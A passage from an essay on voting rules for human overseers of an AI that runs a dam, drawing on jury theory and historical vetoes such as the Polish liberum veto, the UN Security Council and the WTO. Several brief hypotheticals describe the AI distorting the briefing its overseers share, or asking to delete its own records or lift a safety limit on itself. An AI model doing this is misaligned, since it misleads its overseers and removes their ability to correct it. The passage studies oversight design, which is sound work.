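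Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the condition for committees of any size. Majority rule is best if good proposals gain as much on average as bad ones lose, and members are as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one. The case for unanimity weakens quickly as the group grows, because a lone objector among five, for example, is usually wrong. At the dam's error rates, their formula gives a threshold for unanimity of 9 with three overseers, 81 with four and 729 with five.

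The threshold also depends on what share of the AI's proposals are good. If nine in ten are good, a single objection is more likely to be a mistake, and the threshold for three overseers rises from 9 to 81. If only one in ten is good, it falls to 1. Overseers who trust their AI therefore have less reason to insist on unanimity than overseers who suspect it of working against them. Cautious overseers also have less need for unanimity. If each of the three approved only 2% of bad actions but rejected 30% of good ones, the threshold would be 375.

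Wrongly releasing water before the storm seems very unlikely to be more than nine times as harmful as wrongly stopping the release. A wrongful release wastes water and kills fish eggs, whereas a wrongful stop may flood a town. The ratio is more likely to exceed nine if the AI asks to delete its only record of past gate movements or to remove a safety limit on itself, because a delay of a day or two would do little harm and the mistake could be permanent.

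This arithmetic treats the overseers as interchangeable judges of the same question, which is probably its weakest assumption at the dam. Suppose a release would harm only fish, and only the regulator checks for that harm, catching it nine times in ten. If the other two overseers approve every release that is safe for the town and the reservoir, a two-out-of-three rule lets all of these harmful releases through, while unanimity lets through 10%. When each overseer checks for a different danger, a majority can overrule the only one who checked for the danger that is present. Giving the regulator a veto over river flow alone would provide the same protection without requiring its consent for everything else.

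### When the overseers make the same mistake

The 0.1% figure holds only if the overseers err independently, and they may well not. All three might use the same storm forecast, for example. Suppose that in 30% of cases they rely on one shared source, which is wrong one time in ten, and otherwise judge independently. Unanimity then lets through 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or about 3.1% of bad actions. That is still less than the 10% a single overseer lets through, but about thirty times the 0.1% figure. The nine-to-one threshold does not change, because a shared mistake never produces a split vote. But the benefit of unanimity over two out of three shrinks from 2.7 percentage points to 1.9. If the overseers always shared a source, the second and third overseers would add no protection.

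The shared source may be the AI itself. If the AI writes the briefing that all three overseers read, an error or deliberate distortion in it reaches all of them, and when they agree, they are mostly agreeing with the AI. Independent forecasts might then help the town more than another veto would.

*When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, takes this worry further. Standard models treat each additional vote to convict as evidence of guilt. But if someone can capture the judges, an honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when the verdict is unanimous. The paper proposes acquitting when every judge votes to convict and convicting when a few dissent, as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, did. Few people would want an AI to refuse every order that all its overseers support, but quick and complete agreement on a drastic step might be a reason to check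 where everyone got their information.

### When overseers rely on one another's vetoes

The calculation also assumes that overseers vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that this can be irrational under unanimity, even when all jurors want the right verdict. A juror's vote to acquit changes the result only if every other juror votes to convict. In that case the others have presumably seen evidence of guilt, which may outweigh the juror's own doubts, so the juror may do better to vote to convict. If everyone reasons like this, the votes carry less information, and unanimity can convict more innocent people than other rules do. The probability of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise with the size of the jury.

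Suppose their model is applied to three overseers who are each right 90% of the time, consider the two kinds of error equally bad, and expect as many good proposals as bad. In equilibrium, an overseer whose own evidence is against a proposal approves it anyway about 23% of the time. If overseers did this more often, approvals would be such weak evidence that each overseer would do better to follow their own. Each overseer therefore approves a bad action with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.23, or about 31%, and all three approve it 2.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% if everyone followed their own evidence. They still block about 21% of good actions. If only two of the three must approve, following one's own evidence remains rational, and the group approves 2.8% of bad actions and blocks 2.8% of good ones. Unanimity is therefore slightly worse at stopping bad actions and far worse at allowing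 good ones. With six such overseers under unanimity, 5.5% of bad actions get through, compared with one in a million if everyone followed their own evidence.

Overseers have no reason to go along with the others if they themselves consider a wrongful action at least nine times as bad as a wrongful stop. Two approvals against one objection make a proposal nine times as likely to be good as bad, which isn't enough to justify the risk, so the objector should object. In this model, then, strategic approval arises only where unanimity was already the wrong rule. The danger is greatest when the people who wrote the rule were more cautious than the people who apply it. A licence might require three keys because its drafters feared irreversible mistakes, while a duty officer under pressure to keep things moving turns one key, assuming the other two keyholders would have noticed a problem.

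Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Participants voted in groups of three or six, under majority rule or unanimity, and some groups held a straw poll first. Each person privately saw a clue that pointed to the right answer 70% of the time. For unanimity without a straw poll, the theory predicts that people whose clue points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual rates were 36% and 48%. People did vote strategically, but less than predicted in the larger groups, and the groups reached fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The experiment supports Feddersen and Pesendorfer's account of how individuals reason more than their conclusion about which rule is safer.

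Real jurors also talk to each other, and a divided jury often leads to a new trial, not an acquittal. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds both features to the model. If both conviction and acquittal need unanimity, a juror's vote can matter whether the others all favour conviction or all favour acquittal, so the juror has less reason to assume that the others have seen evidence of guilt. The dam's overseers can also talk, and a halt that leads to a revised proposal is more like a mistrial than an acquittal. This works only if there is time for another round, and there may not be on Thursday night.

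### What happens if nobody agrees

A veto lets an overseer block an action, but it doesn't protect the overseer from the consequences of inaction. The utility can use its veto to get what it needs, because the default outcome keeps water in the lake. The flood agency has the same formal power, but its veto is of very little use before the storm, because the agency fears that the gates will stay as they are.

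Buchanan and Tullock's theory allows for this. The next chapter of their book, *The Rule of Unanimity*, treats a failure to act together as a failure to remove an external cost. They also compare the total cost of joint decisions with the cost of leaving things as they are. If leaving the gates alone would cost 40 in the units of the earlier table, joint control is worth having under a two-out-of-three rule, which costs 30, but not under unanimity, which costs 50. The claim that external costs are zero at unanimity is true only of costs that come from the group's decisions, so it doesn't cover damage from the storm, which happens whether or not anyone consents.

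A small change in the default can determine whether the overseers can agree. In the earlier example, with the lake at 90 million cubic metres, all three overseers would accept any level between 86 and 90 million. If the default were 84 million, no change would satisfy both the flood agency and the utility. If they expected the storm to raise the lake to 96 million, they would all prefer any level between 80 and 96 million to doing nothing. A default that is worse for everyone can therefore make agreement easier, provided the overseers recognise in time that it is worse.

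Evidence from governments also suggests that vetoes block both harmful and helpful changes. Tsebelis cites Robert Franzese's finding that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing pattern of budget deficits. Italy, with high debt, kept running high deficits, and Switzerland, with low debt, kept running low ones. In a study of inflation in 87 countries, Daniel Treisman found that federal systems, which have many veto players, tended to preserve low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones.

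The people who write the rules can often choose what happens by default when overseers disagree. In some countries, last year's budget continues by law if the legislature fails to pass a new one. The dam licence could likewise require the AI to lower the lake before any forecast storm unless all three overseers agreed to cancel. The flood agency's veto would then protect the town, and the utility would need the others' consent to keep its water. At the same error rates, the three overseers would wrongly cancel only 0.1% of the drawdowns the town needed, but would fail to cancel 27.1% of the needless ones.

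## What happened when any one deputy could stop the Polish-Lithuanian parliament?

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, formed in 1569, is the best-known example of a state whose legislators each held a veto. Its parliament, the *Sejm*, consisted of the king, a senate of bishops and high officials, and a chamber of deputies. Nobles elected the deputies, who at first numbered about 170, at local assemblies. From the later seventeenth century, a single deputy's objection could end a session and void everything it had already agreed. This power was called the *liberum veto*, Latin for "free veto".

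The nobles justified the veto by appealing to their equality. Rich and poor nobles had the same political rights, and each deputy answered to a local assembly, so outvoting even one region meant treating its nobles as inferiors. Defenders also valued the veto as a check on the king, who could hand out offices and land to win support.

For a long time, though, a single objection didn't have to stop a measure. Choińska-Mika's *Zgoda wszystkich czy arytmetyka?* ("The consent of all, or arithmetic?") describes how early deputies weighed opinions instead of counting them, tried to persuade their opponents, and sometimes passed a measure despite a few protests. They distrusted counting partly because someone could bribe deputies to get a majority. *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto* (Lewandowska-Malec, 2025), a review of a recent book on the subject, explains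 that they could also postpone a disputed matter to the next session, or pass a law that bound only the regions whose deputies had accepted it.

### The session of 1652

The law limited an ordinary session to six weeks, and from 1633 it barred extensions. In those six weeks, deputies had to find money for the army and deal with requests from dozens of local assemblies. They usually extended the session anyway, so anyone could challenge decisions made after the deadline as illegal.

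On March 9, 1652, Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Lithuania, objected to a further extension of the session and walked out. The chamber noticed his objection only after a second deputy protested. The marshal, or speaker, Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro, suspended business in the hope that Siciński would return and withdraw the objection. Nobody could find him, and on March 11 Fredro closed the session with no laws passed.

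Siciński had objected only to the extension, but his objection disrupted other business too. *The Sejm in the English Periodical Press (Newsbooks), 1641–1660* (Kalinowska, 2025) quotes a London paper that called the unanimity rule "a strange custom" and reported that the king didn't get the funds he needed for a war, talks with the Cossacks remained unfinished, and the Muscovite ambassador couldn't deliver his message.

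Historians disagree about how much blame Siciński deserves. The Lithuanian chancellor at the time wrote that he had slipped away like a thief, and later generations made him a symbol of national decline. Choińska-Mika points out that he acted within the law. Dąbrowski (2003), in *Zasada jednomyślności w rozwoju polskiego parlamentaryzmu do roku 1652*, adds that seventeenth-century sessions often dispersed without an extension, and that the sources disagree about which district Siciński represented.

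In Lewandowska-Malec's view, Fredro was entitled to take the protest into account, and his mistake was accepting it from a deputy who had left. An objector who leaves ends the discussion because the others can no longer negotiate with him. The same problem would arise at the dam if the utility vetoed a release and then stopped answering its phone.

### From one protest to a general power

Fredro's decision became a rule because the threat was useful. In 1661 the magnate Bogusław Radziwiłł arrived near the end of an extended session and threatened to break it up unless the chamber withdrew a resolution against the Arians, a Protestant group that rejected the Trinity. The chamber gave in, and the session went on to pass 143 laws.

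Three years later, the royal court was so determined to convict a powerful opponent, Jerzy Lubomirski, that the session of 1664–65 continued despite repeated protests. It passed no laws, but the verdict stood. Lubomirski's supporters then insisted that the chamber respect any deputy's protest at any stage. According to Choińska-Mika, they only wanted to restore their patron, but more and more nobles came to accept their interpretation as the norm.

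From 1666 the marshal had to suspend business whenever a deputy objected, while the session's six-week limit kept running. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before its legal time ran out for the first time. In 1688 a session collapsed before the chamber had elected a marshal.

Many nobles saw the danger. They tried to separate protests based on law from those that served private interests, and to bind deputies with oaths and instructions. None of this worked. One difficulty was that somebody would have had to judge which protests were genuine, and whoever did so would have controlled the veto.

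*The Curious evolution of the "liberum veto"* (2012), a doctoral dissertation, argues that the nobles who first defended the veto, in the 1660s and early 1670s, were resisting a king who wanted to strengthen the monarchy by illegal means. Their opponents soon copied the tactic for selfish ends. Fredro is an example of the original motive. In 1660, eight years after he closed the session, the court was preparing major constitutional reforms, and he published a defence of the right to object as a way for a minority to protect the constitution from a reckless majority.

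### How many sessions failed

About 150 sessions met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them, or 35%, passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of the 53 failures to the veto. The share of failures rose from reign to reign:

| Reign | Sessions | Passed laws | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| John III Sobieski (1674–96) | 12 | 6 | 6 (50%) |
| Augustus II (1697–1733) | 18 | 8 | 10 (56%) |
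| Augustus III (1734–63) | 14 | 1 | 13 (93%) |

The figures for John III come from *The Legislative process at the Sejms during the reign of Jan III* (2021), and those for Augustus II from the historian Piotr Wandycz. The last row counts the sessions that Perłakowski (2021) describes in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, a history of the Sejm under the two Saxon kings. Counts differ slightly because historians disagree about which irregular meetings to include.

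Some sessions failed without a formal veto. Augustus II recalled the session of 1728 because he was gravely ill, and he died during the session of 1733. Perłakowski thinks that obstruction did more harm than the veto proper, because it kept deputies from even reading and discussing the bills. In 1746, for example, opponents dragged out the debates until time was short, then protested against a proposal to continue by candlelight, and the session ended without a result. These tactics worked because a session could run past its fixed end only with everyone's consent, so they depended on the veto even when nobody used it.

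### Taxes and the army

Defence suffered most, because only the Sejm could approve new taxes and troops. In 1736, during the only successful session of Augustus III's reign, deputies appointed two commissions to plan a larger army. The plans came before five sessions between 1738 and 1748, all of which ended without passing anything.

The tax bills were ready in 1740, but the Potocki family and its allies exploited a quarrel between regions until the deputies went home. In 1744 the court had a full set of drafts and the support of the rival Czartoryski family, but Perłakowski concludes that Russia wrecked the session. He calls the decade a wasted last chance to reform the state.

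Government didn't stop altogether, because councils of senators, which decided by majority, took over some of the work on the army, finance and diplomacy. But the king decided when they met and what they discussed, and the Sejm still had to approve their decisions. The veto's defenders wanted to restrain the king, yet the veto pushed daily business into a body whose agenda he controlled. This fits Tsebelis's point that officials gain freedom when the veto players above them are deadlocked.

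### Deputies who acted for someone else

A deputy who broke up a session often did so on behalf of a *magnate*, one of the great landowners who dominated politics. In 1702 Kazimierz Pac, a supporter of the Sapieha family, disrupted a session because the king had passed him over for an office. The Czartoryskis broke up the session of 1754 because they feared it would annul a division of estates that they had profited from. Stanisław Poniatowski, the deputy who ended the session of 1762, became king two years later and eventually backed the veto's abolition.

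Foreign courts used the same method. Perłakowski attributes the failures of the 1720 and 1722 sessions to Russia, which had Prussian help in 1720. For several years, French diplomats aimed for every session under the Saxon kings to fail. The three powers had different aims, but all wanted the Sejm to do nothing, and an envoy needed to win over only one deputy to stop it. The 1726 session, one of the more successful, survived partly because the Russian and Prussian envoys failed to cooperate.

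The nobles had wanted a veto because a king might buy a majority, but buying one deputy is easier than buying eighty-six out of 170. The veto made the Sejm harder to bribe into acting but much easier to bribe into doing nothing. That trade is good only if inaction is safe, and the Commonwealth's neighbours wanted the Sejm to do nothing.

Eventually Russia protected the veto directly. Between 1764 and 1766, reformers introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters. Russia, which had troops in the country, responded by forcing a new settlement. Its ambassador had leading opponents arrested and deported, and in 1768 the Sejm passed the *Cardinal Laws*, which declared the veto and the free election of kings permanent. A treaty made Russia the guarantor of this constitution, so any attempt to abolish the veto, which had protected each noble against the majority, now gave Russia a pretext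 to intervene.

### Majority rule by confederation

The nobles could openly get around the veto by forming a *confederation*, a sworn league for a stated purpose. A session of the Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority. In 1696 a deputy broke up the session that had to arrange the election of a new king, and the other deputies revived it almost at once by forming a confederation. From 1702 to 1717, the whole Commonwealth operated under a confederation.

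Confederation was a public and familiar procedure, so it was much less objectionable than a secret override. The Great Sejm of 1788–92 met as a confederation and was able to adopt the Constitution of May 3, 1791. The constitution replaced the liberum veto with majority voting and required three-quarters of the votes on the most important matters.

But a confederated session let a majority bind an unwilling minority, which the veto existed to prevent, and the minority could deny that the session had any right to bind them. At Lublin in 1703, after the chamber expelled several deputies from Greater Poland, many of the region's nobles walked out. The session worked very efficiently without them and raised the army to almost 50,000 men. That July, the nobles of Greater Poland formed their own confederation and rejected all the session's decisions. The country was already at war with Sweden, and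 the dispute deepened its internal split.

The Commonwealth also had no way to reserve confederations for good causes. In 1732 the Russian envoy had instructions to break up the Sejm and, if that failed, to organise a confederation against the king. Russia used a confederated session, which decided by majority, to pass the Cardinal Laws, which made the unanimity rule permanent. In 1793 another confederated session, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, ratified the loss of a large part of the country. Anyone who designs a way around a veto has to decide who may use it, and the Commonwealth left that to whoever could gather enough support or troops.

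The Silent Sejm of 1717 avoided some of these problems because the real bargaining came first. After a revolt by confederated nobles against the king's Saxon troops, the two sides negotiated for months and then ratified the result in a single day, with very little debate. The settlement created a permanent budget for the army. Perłakowski rejects the old story that a Russian envoy surrounded the building with soldiers and forbade anyone to speak, because the negotiators had shut the envoy out of the final talks and some people did speak. Nobles protested against how the laws had passed, but they didn't question the content. Both parties' agreement seems to have given the laws an authority that the procedure alone didn't.

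### Did the veto ruin the state?

Russia, Prussia and Austria took the last of the Commonwealth's territory in 1795. The traditional explanation puts much of the blame on the veto. It draws heavily on the Polish historian Władysław Konopczyński, whose 1918 book on the veto reached western readers in a French edition. Perłakowski considers this explanation one-sided. The Sejm still passed important laws under Augustus II, and nobles still learned politics and argued about reform there.

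Lewandowska-Malec looks for the causes outside the chamber. Kings started wars to advance their dynasties, epidemics killed a large part of the population, and the magnates grew stronger as ordinary nobles became poorer. She also thinks the nobles had good reason to fear their kings, because several tried to make the elected crown hereditary by having a successor chosen during their own lifetime.

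Neighbouring powers could also decide matters by force, without using the veto. In 1733 most of the nobles at the royal election chose Stanisław Leszczyński, but a Russian corps of 60,000 men put Augustus III on the throne instead. Abolishing the veto in 1791 didn't save the state either. Russia invaded the next year, and the new constitution fell. But the reform came too late to be a fair test of whether ending the veto could save the state, because the neighbours had already had decades to build up their armies while the Sejm failed to enlarge its own.

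Perłakowski's account of the years around 1720 suggests how the explanations fit together. Russia couldn't replace Augustus II by force then, so it set out to wreck his reforms by breaking up sessions. The hostile neighbours and selfish magnates had other origins, but the veto gave them an easy way to get what they wanted when using an army would have been too expensive or too risky. The veto probably contributed to the collapse without being its only cause.

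### Whom the veto protected

The veto arguably did some good too. Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, argues that the Commonwealth's institutions protected the nobles' freedom and property, restrained the king and made room for religious differences. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, religious division raises the external costs of majority rule, because the majority may persecute everyone else. Li, Roland and Xie, in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, reach a similar result with a formal model. If a society has little cohesion, groups may fight over the government because whoever controls it can persecute the rest, and only an individual veto against persecution removes that danger.

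Radziwiłł's threat in 1661 fits this argument well, since it made the chamber drop a measure against a religious minority. In 1650 a Calvinist deputy, Stanisław Chrząstowski, made a similar threat, declaring that he would take up no other business, especially national defence, until the Sejm had dealt with the position of religious dissenters. But both men protected a minority by using their power over unrelated matters. Under the model of Li and colleagues, the veto would cover only persecution, so no one could have used it to hold up the army's pay.

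The veto's protection was also incomplete. The laws of 1717 included measures against dissenters among the nobility despite the veto. It protected only people with a deputy in the chamber, which excluded the peasants, whom the London paper of 1652 described as the nobles' "absolute slaves". The American politician John Calhoun later cited the Polish system as evidence that government by mutual consent could work even in an extreme form, according to the blog post *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule*. Calhoun was also a leading defender of slavery and wanted the southern states to be able to block federal laws. People who hold a veto may use it to keep control over those who don't.

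### What made this veto so destructive

Any unanimity rule lets one person block a decision, but the risk of a block grows with the number of people who can object. Suppose each of 170 deputies had an independent 1% chance of objecting for a bad reason. At least one would do so in about 82% of sessions (1 − 0.99¹⁷⁰). With three overseers, as at the dam, the figure is 3%. Keeping the group small protects much less against deliberate capture than against these chance objections, because an outsider who wants to paralyse the group still has to win over only one member.

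A deputy also didn't have to give a reason for objecting, propose an alternative or, after 1652, even stay in the building. Losing the session hurt the whole country, while any bribe or favour went to the objector. If deputies had needed to defend their objections in person and renew them every few days, selling a veto would at least have taken more work and been more visible.

The veto voided unrelated business because the nobles treated all the laws of a session as a whole. A deputy who disliked one clause could therefore threaten the army's pay, the courts and foreign treaties at the same time. This gave objectors far more bargaining power than they needed to protect themselves. An equivalent rule at the dam would make the regulator's objection to one release also switch off the leak alarms and cancel last week's repairs.

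Nobody inside the ordinary system could break a deadlock. The king couldn't overrule a deputy, the marshal had to suspend business, and the next regular session was normally two years away and just as easy to stop. In the meantime, taxes and the army stayed as they were, however much the neighbouring states had changed. An ordinary session could abolish the veto only if no deputy objected.

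## What do other veto and unanimity institutions show?

Other institutions have given vetoes to fewer parties than the Polish parliament did, or limited them to fewer matters. Their members have also found lawful and unlawful ways to bypass a veto.

### The Roman tribunes

According to tradition, Rome's indebted commoners, the plebeians, left the city together in 494 BC. To bring them back, the patrician nobles who governed Rome granted them their own officials, the *tribunes of the plebs*. A tribune could step in when a magistrate was about to punish a citizen, and could veto the acts of magistrates, including the two consuls who headed the state. The plebeians swore to kill anyone who harmed a tribune.

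Rome eventually had ten tribunes at a time, each serving a year, and any of them could also veto the others' proposals. A veto left things as they were, which was a safe default when the danger was an official about to flog a debtor. Tribunes had to object in person and could not spend a night outside the city, so they couldn't object and then disappear, as Siciński did in 1652.

The tribunes' power soon reached well beyond protecting individuals. According to Roman tradition, two tribunes, Licinius and Sextius, proposed laws on debt, land and access to the consulship, which fellow tribunes vetoed on the patricians' behalf. To force the laws through, Licinius and Sextius blocked the election of senior magistrates for five years in the 370s BC. Historians doubt that the stoppage lasted so long, but the laws passed in about 367 BC.

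In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to reclaim public land from rich families who held more than the law allowed and give it to poorer citizens. The Senate, many of whose members stood to lose land, got another tribune, Marcus Octavius, to veto the bill. The tribunes' veto was meant to protect plebeians, but Octavius used it to protect large landowners from a law that most plebeians wanted.

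Nobody could lawfully override Octavius, so Gracchus asked the plebeian assembly to remove him from office, which it had never done to a tribune before. The assembly voted in 35 blocks called tribes. According to ancient accounts, Gracchus paused the vote after 17 tribes had voted for removal and begged Octavius to give way. Octavius refused, the eighteenth tribe completed the majority, and the land bill passed. Later that year a mob led by Rome's chief priest killed Gracchus, who was seeking a second term.

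Gracchus argued that a tribune who works against the people has forfeited the office. This is a serious argument, since the veto existed for the people's sake. But if a majority can dismiss any tribune who objects, the veto no longer protects anyone from the majority. In 67 BC a tribune named Trebellius withdrew his veto after 17 tribes had voted to remove him. The equivalent at the dam would be the utility and the flood agency voting mid-dispute to remove the regulator as an overseer.

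### Thirteen states and one import duty

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect in 1781. Congress could ask the thirteen states for money but couldn't levy taxes, and it could gain that power only if every state legislature agreed to amend the Articles. If one refused, Congress stayed short of money while its war debts grew. The veto protected Americans from new national taxes, which mattered to them because the war they were fighting had begun partly over taxes from a distant government. It also protected the income of states with busy ports, which collected duties on goods that people in neighbouring states often bought.

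In 1781 Congress proposed a 5% duty on imports to pay its debts. Rhode Island rejected the plan in November 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its approval. Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty limited to 25 years and collectors appointed by the states. The plan failed because New York insisted on keeping more control over the collectors than Congress would accept. So replacing Rhode Island's politicians in 1782 wouldn't have solved the problem for long.

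Rhode Island sent no delegates to the convention of 1787. The convention wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it, which the Articles of Confederation didn't permit. But it would bind only the states that ratified it, so a state that objected could stay out. New Hampshire became the ninth to ratify in June 1788. The new government opened in 1789 without North Carolina and Rhode Island, and George Washington signed an import duty into law on July 4 of that year.

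Rhode Island's freedom to stay out was limited. It ratified the Constitution in May 1790, by two votes, after the other states had threatened to cut off its trade. Leaving the objector behind also works only if the parties can divide what they share, and the dam's overseers can't divide the river.

### The five permanent members of the Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision that isn't procedural. An abstention or an absence doesn't count as a veto. If the Council fails to act, the situation it was discussing, often a war, continues.

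Defenders of this veto argue that it holds the UN together, even if it doesn't produce good decisions. If the UN tried to enforce a binding measure against a great power, they say, that power would leave or fight, and the UN would break down. The United States never joined the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, and Germany, Japan and Italy all left it. No permanent member has left the UN. The veto may well be one reason, although great powers also stay for the influence and the contacts.

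Permanent members of the UN Security Council have cast vetoes since February 1946. The Soviet Union and later Russia have used the veto most, more than a hundred times, followed by the United States with more than eighty. Britain and France last used it in 1989. From January 2025 to October 2026, vetoes stopped seven texts. The United States blocked two on Gaza. Russia blocked two on Ukraine and one on Western Sahara, and joined China in blocking one on Iran's nuclear programme and one on the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Permanent members regularly use the veto to shield themselves and their partners. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute is supposed to abstain from some of the votes about it, but members have mostly ignored this rule.

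A veto can also end an existing operation if its authorisation expires and has to be renewed. In 2014 the Council authorised UN aid convoys to enter Syria at four border crossings without the government's consent, but only for a limited period, so Russia and China could object at every renewal. After their vetoes in December 2019 and July 2020, the Council reduced the number of crossings to two and then to one.

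In November 1950, during the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted the *Uniting for Peace* resolution as a partial way around the veto. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting against a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including the use of force. The Council's call for an emergency session is procedural, so no member can veto it. When Britain and France vetoed action over their attack on Egypt in 1956, the Assembly met and set up the first large UN peacekeeping force. In March 2022 it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, but the war continued. Because the Assembly can only recommend, this workaround works best on countries that care about its opinion or depend on others that do.

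### The European Union and Hungary

EU decisions on foreign policy generally need the support of all 27 governments. Small countries see this requirement as a possible safeguard, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux*. Under the usual alternative, a *qualified majority*, 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population can outvote the rest.

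The EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The freeze and other sanctions lapsed every six months unless all 27 governments renewed them (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). Any government could therefore threaten twice a year to let them lapse unless it got something it wanted. Euractiv reports that Hungary, under Viktor Orbán, repeatedly used its leverage over EU decisions to win concessions, including guarantees for the Druzhba oil pipeline.

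On December 12, 2025, the EU moved the legal basis for its freeze of about €210 billion to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article is meant for economic emergencies, requires only a qualified majority and gives the European Parliament no vote. One government could previously end the freeze by refusing to renew it, but now the freeze continues until a qualified majority votes to end it. The European Commission must complete its first annual review of the freeze by December 31, 2026.

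The legality of this exit is doubtful. The regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, presents the worsening security situation as a threat to the EU's economic stability. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze still mainly serves foreign policy, so adopting it by majority violates the treaties. Orbán also called it unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly stated on the record that it should not set a precedent for bypassing unanimity.

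Kreilinger warned that Hungary might retaliate by vetoing everything else that needed unanimity. The EU had also been using the article more often, adopting five regulations under it in the twelve years before 2022, six in 2022 and 2023, and two more in 2025. Using an emergency power seems to make it easier to use again.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election, but Hungary's new government, under Péter Magyar, kept using the veto in Ukraine's talks on joining the EU. *Friends on Ukraine’s Terms?* (Jarábik, 2026) describes how Hungary agreed to open the first block of talks in June after Ukraine recognised its concerns about the rights of ethnic Hungarians. By September, Hungary's further support depended on new minority-rights laws, according to Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026). In October, Hungary let half of the remaining talks go ahead after Ukraine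 changed its rules on minority languages, but blocked the other half, according to *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (Zoria, 2026). Republika English's *Hungary plans to withdraw its blockade of Ukraine's EU accession talks* (2026) reported that diplomats said in November that Hungary had agreed to drop its objections to the last two blocks.

This use of the veto is easier to defend than Orbán's bargaining over the pipeline. The new government asked for something connected to the decision, on behalf of people the decision affects, and gave way in stages as Ukraine made changes. Ukraine might reasonably reply that each concession led to another demand.

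EU countries other than Hungary have also used the unanimity rule. Slovenia blocked a joint EU statement on Israeli settlements in August 2026. France, Luxembourg and Greece recently won special deals through the rule, according to *Elkezdett ragadni az orbáni példa* in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

In September, eleven governments, including those of Germany and France, asked the EU's foreign policy chief to limit vetoes. They want more use of *constructive abstention*, in which a government sits out a decision without blocking it. They also want governments to raise concerns early and not tie decisions to unrelated disputes. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* describes any change as unlikely soon, because extending majority voting requires a unanimous decision. Decisions with military implications must stay unanimous in any case.

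### The empty court of the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes between its 166 members. A panel rules first, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven judges. Until the WTO was founded in 1995, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. The founders removed that veto, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But they still required consensus to appoint judges, so any one member can block an appointment.

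From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. It argued that the judges had created obligations that governments never accepted, treated their own rulings as binding precedent and missed deadlines. Several other governments shared some of these complaints. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case.

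A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, and the ruling can't take effect while the appeal is pending. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on nickel ore exports in a case brought by the EU. So by vetoing appointments, one member made it possible for any losing member to block a ruling against it. About 130 governments repeatedly backed a proposal to fill the seats, and the United States blocked it each time.

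In April 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others agreed in advance to use arbitration in place of appeals in WTO disputes among themselves. WTO rules already let two governments send a dispute to arbitration, so nobody had to break or stretch a rule. The arrangement produced its first ruling in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the EU over frozen chips. It binds only the governments that join it, and the United States has stayed out.

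A dam licence could contain the same flaw. If it named a river commissioner to settle deadlocks, but all three overseers had to agree on each new commissioner, the utility could keep the post empty by withholding its agreement. The licence would need to specify who serves while the post is vacant.

### Two keys for a nuclear missile

The American *two-person rule* requires at least two authorised people to be present around a nuclear weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Each officer can therefore block one irreversible act, the launch. If either does, the missile stays in its silo, which is normally safe.

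The two-person rule for nuclear launches protects against unauthorised launches caused by theft, coercion, madness or mistakes. An officer who refuses a genuine order gains nothing and faces a court martial, so officers have little reason to abuse their power to refuse. The military still limited each officer's power to block a launch, because an enemy who expected refusals might not be deterred from attacking. Five launch centres share control of 50 missiles, and crews in any two of them can normally launch the missiles without the rest. The president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, so the rule does not protect against a terrible order that is properly authorised.

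Checks of this kind tend to fail when they become routine and people skip them. In August 2007, airmen at a base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours because one crew after another had skipped its inspection.

### What makes a veto tolerable

| Institution | Possible blockers | Price of blocking | What a block can stop | Way round it |
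|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman tribunes | 10 | Had to object in person, and risked the voters' anger | Almost any public act in the city | None set in advance; the assembly removed Octavius |
| Articles of Confederation | 13 | Very low, until the other states threatened Rhode Island's trade | Any amendment, including a federal tax | None in the Articles; nine states formed a new union |
| UN Security Council | 5 | Criticism, and since 2022 a debate in the Assembly | Any decision that isn't procedural | The Assembly can recommend action |
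| EU foreign policy | 27 | Lost goodwill | Most joint decisions, and renewals of sanctions | Abstention; the disputed use of Article 122 |
| WTO appointments | 166 | Very low | New judges, and through them final rulings | Arbitration among willing members |
| Two-person rule | 2 in each launch centre | Court martial for refusing a valid order | That crew's part in a launch | Crews in other centres |

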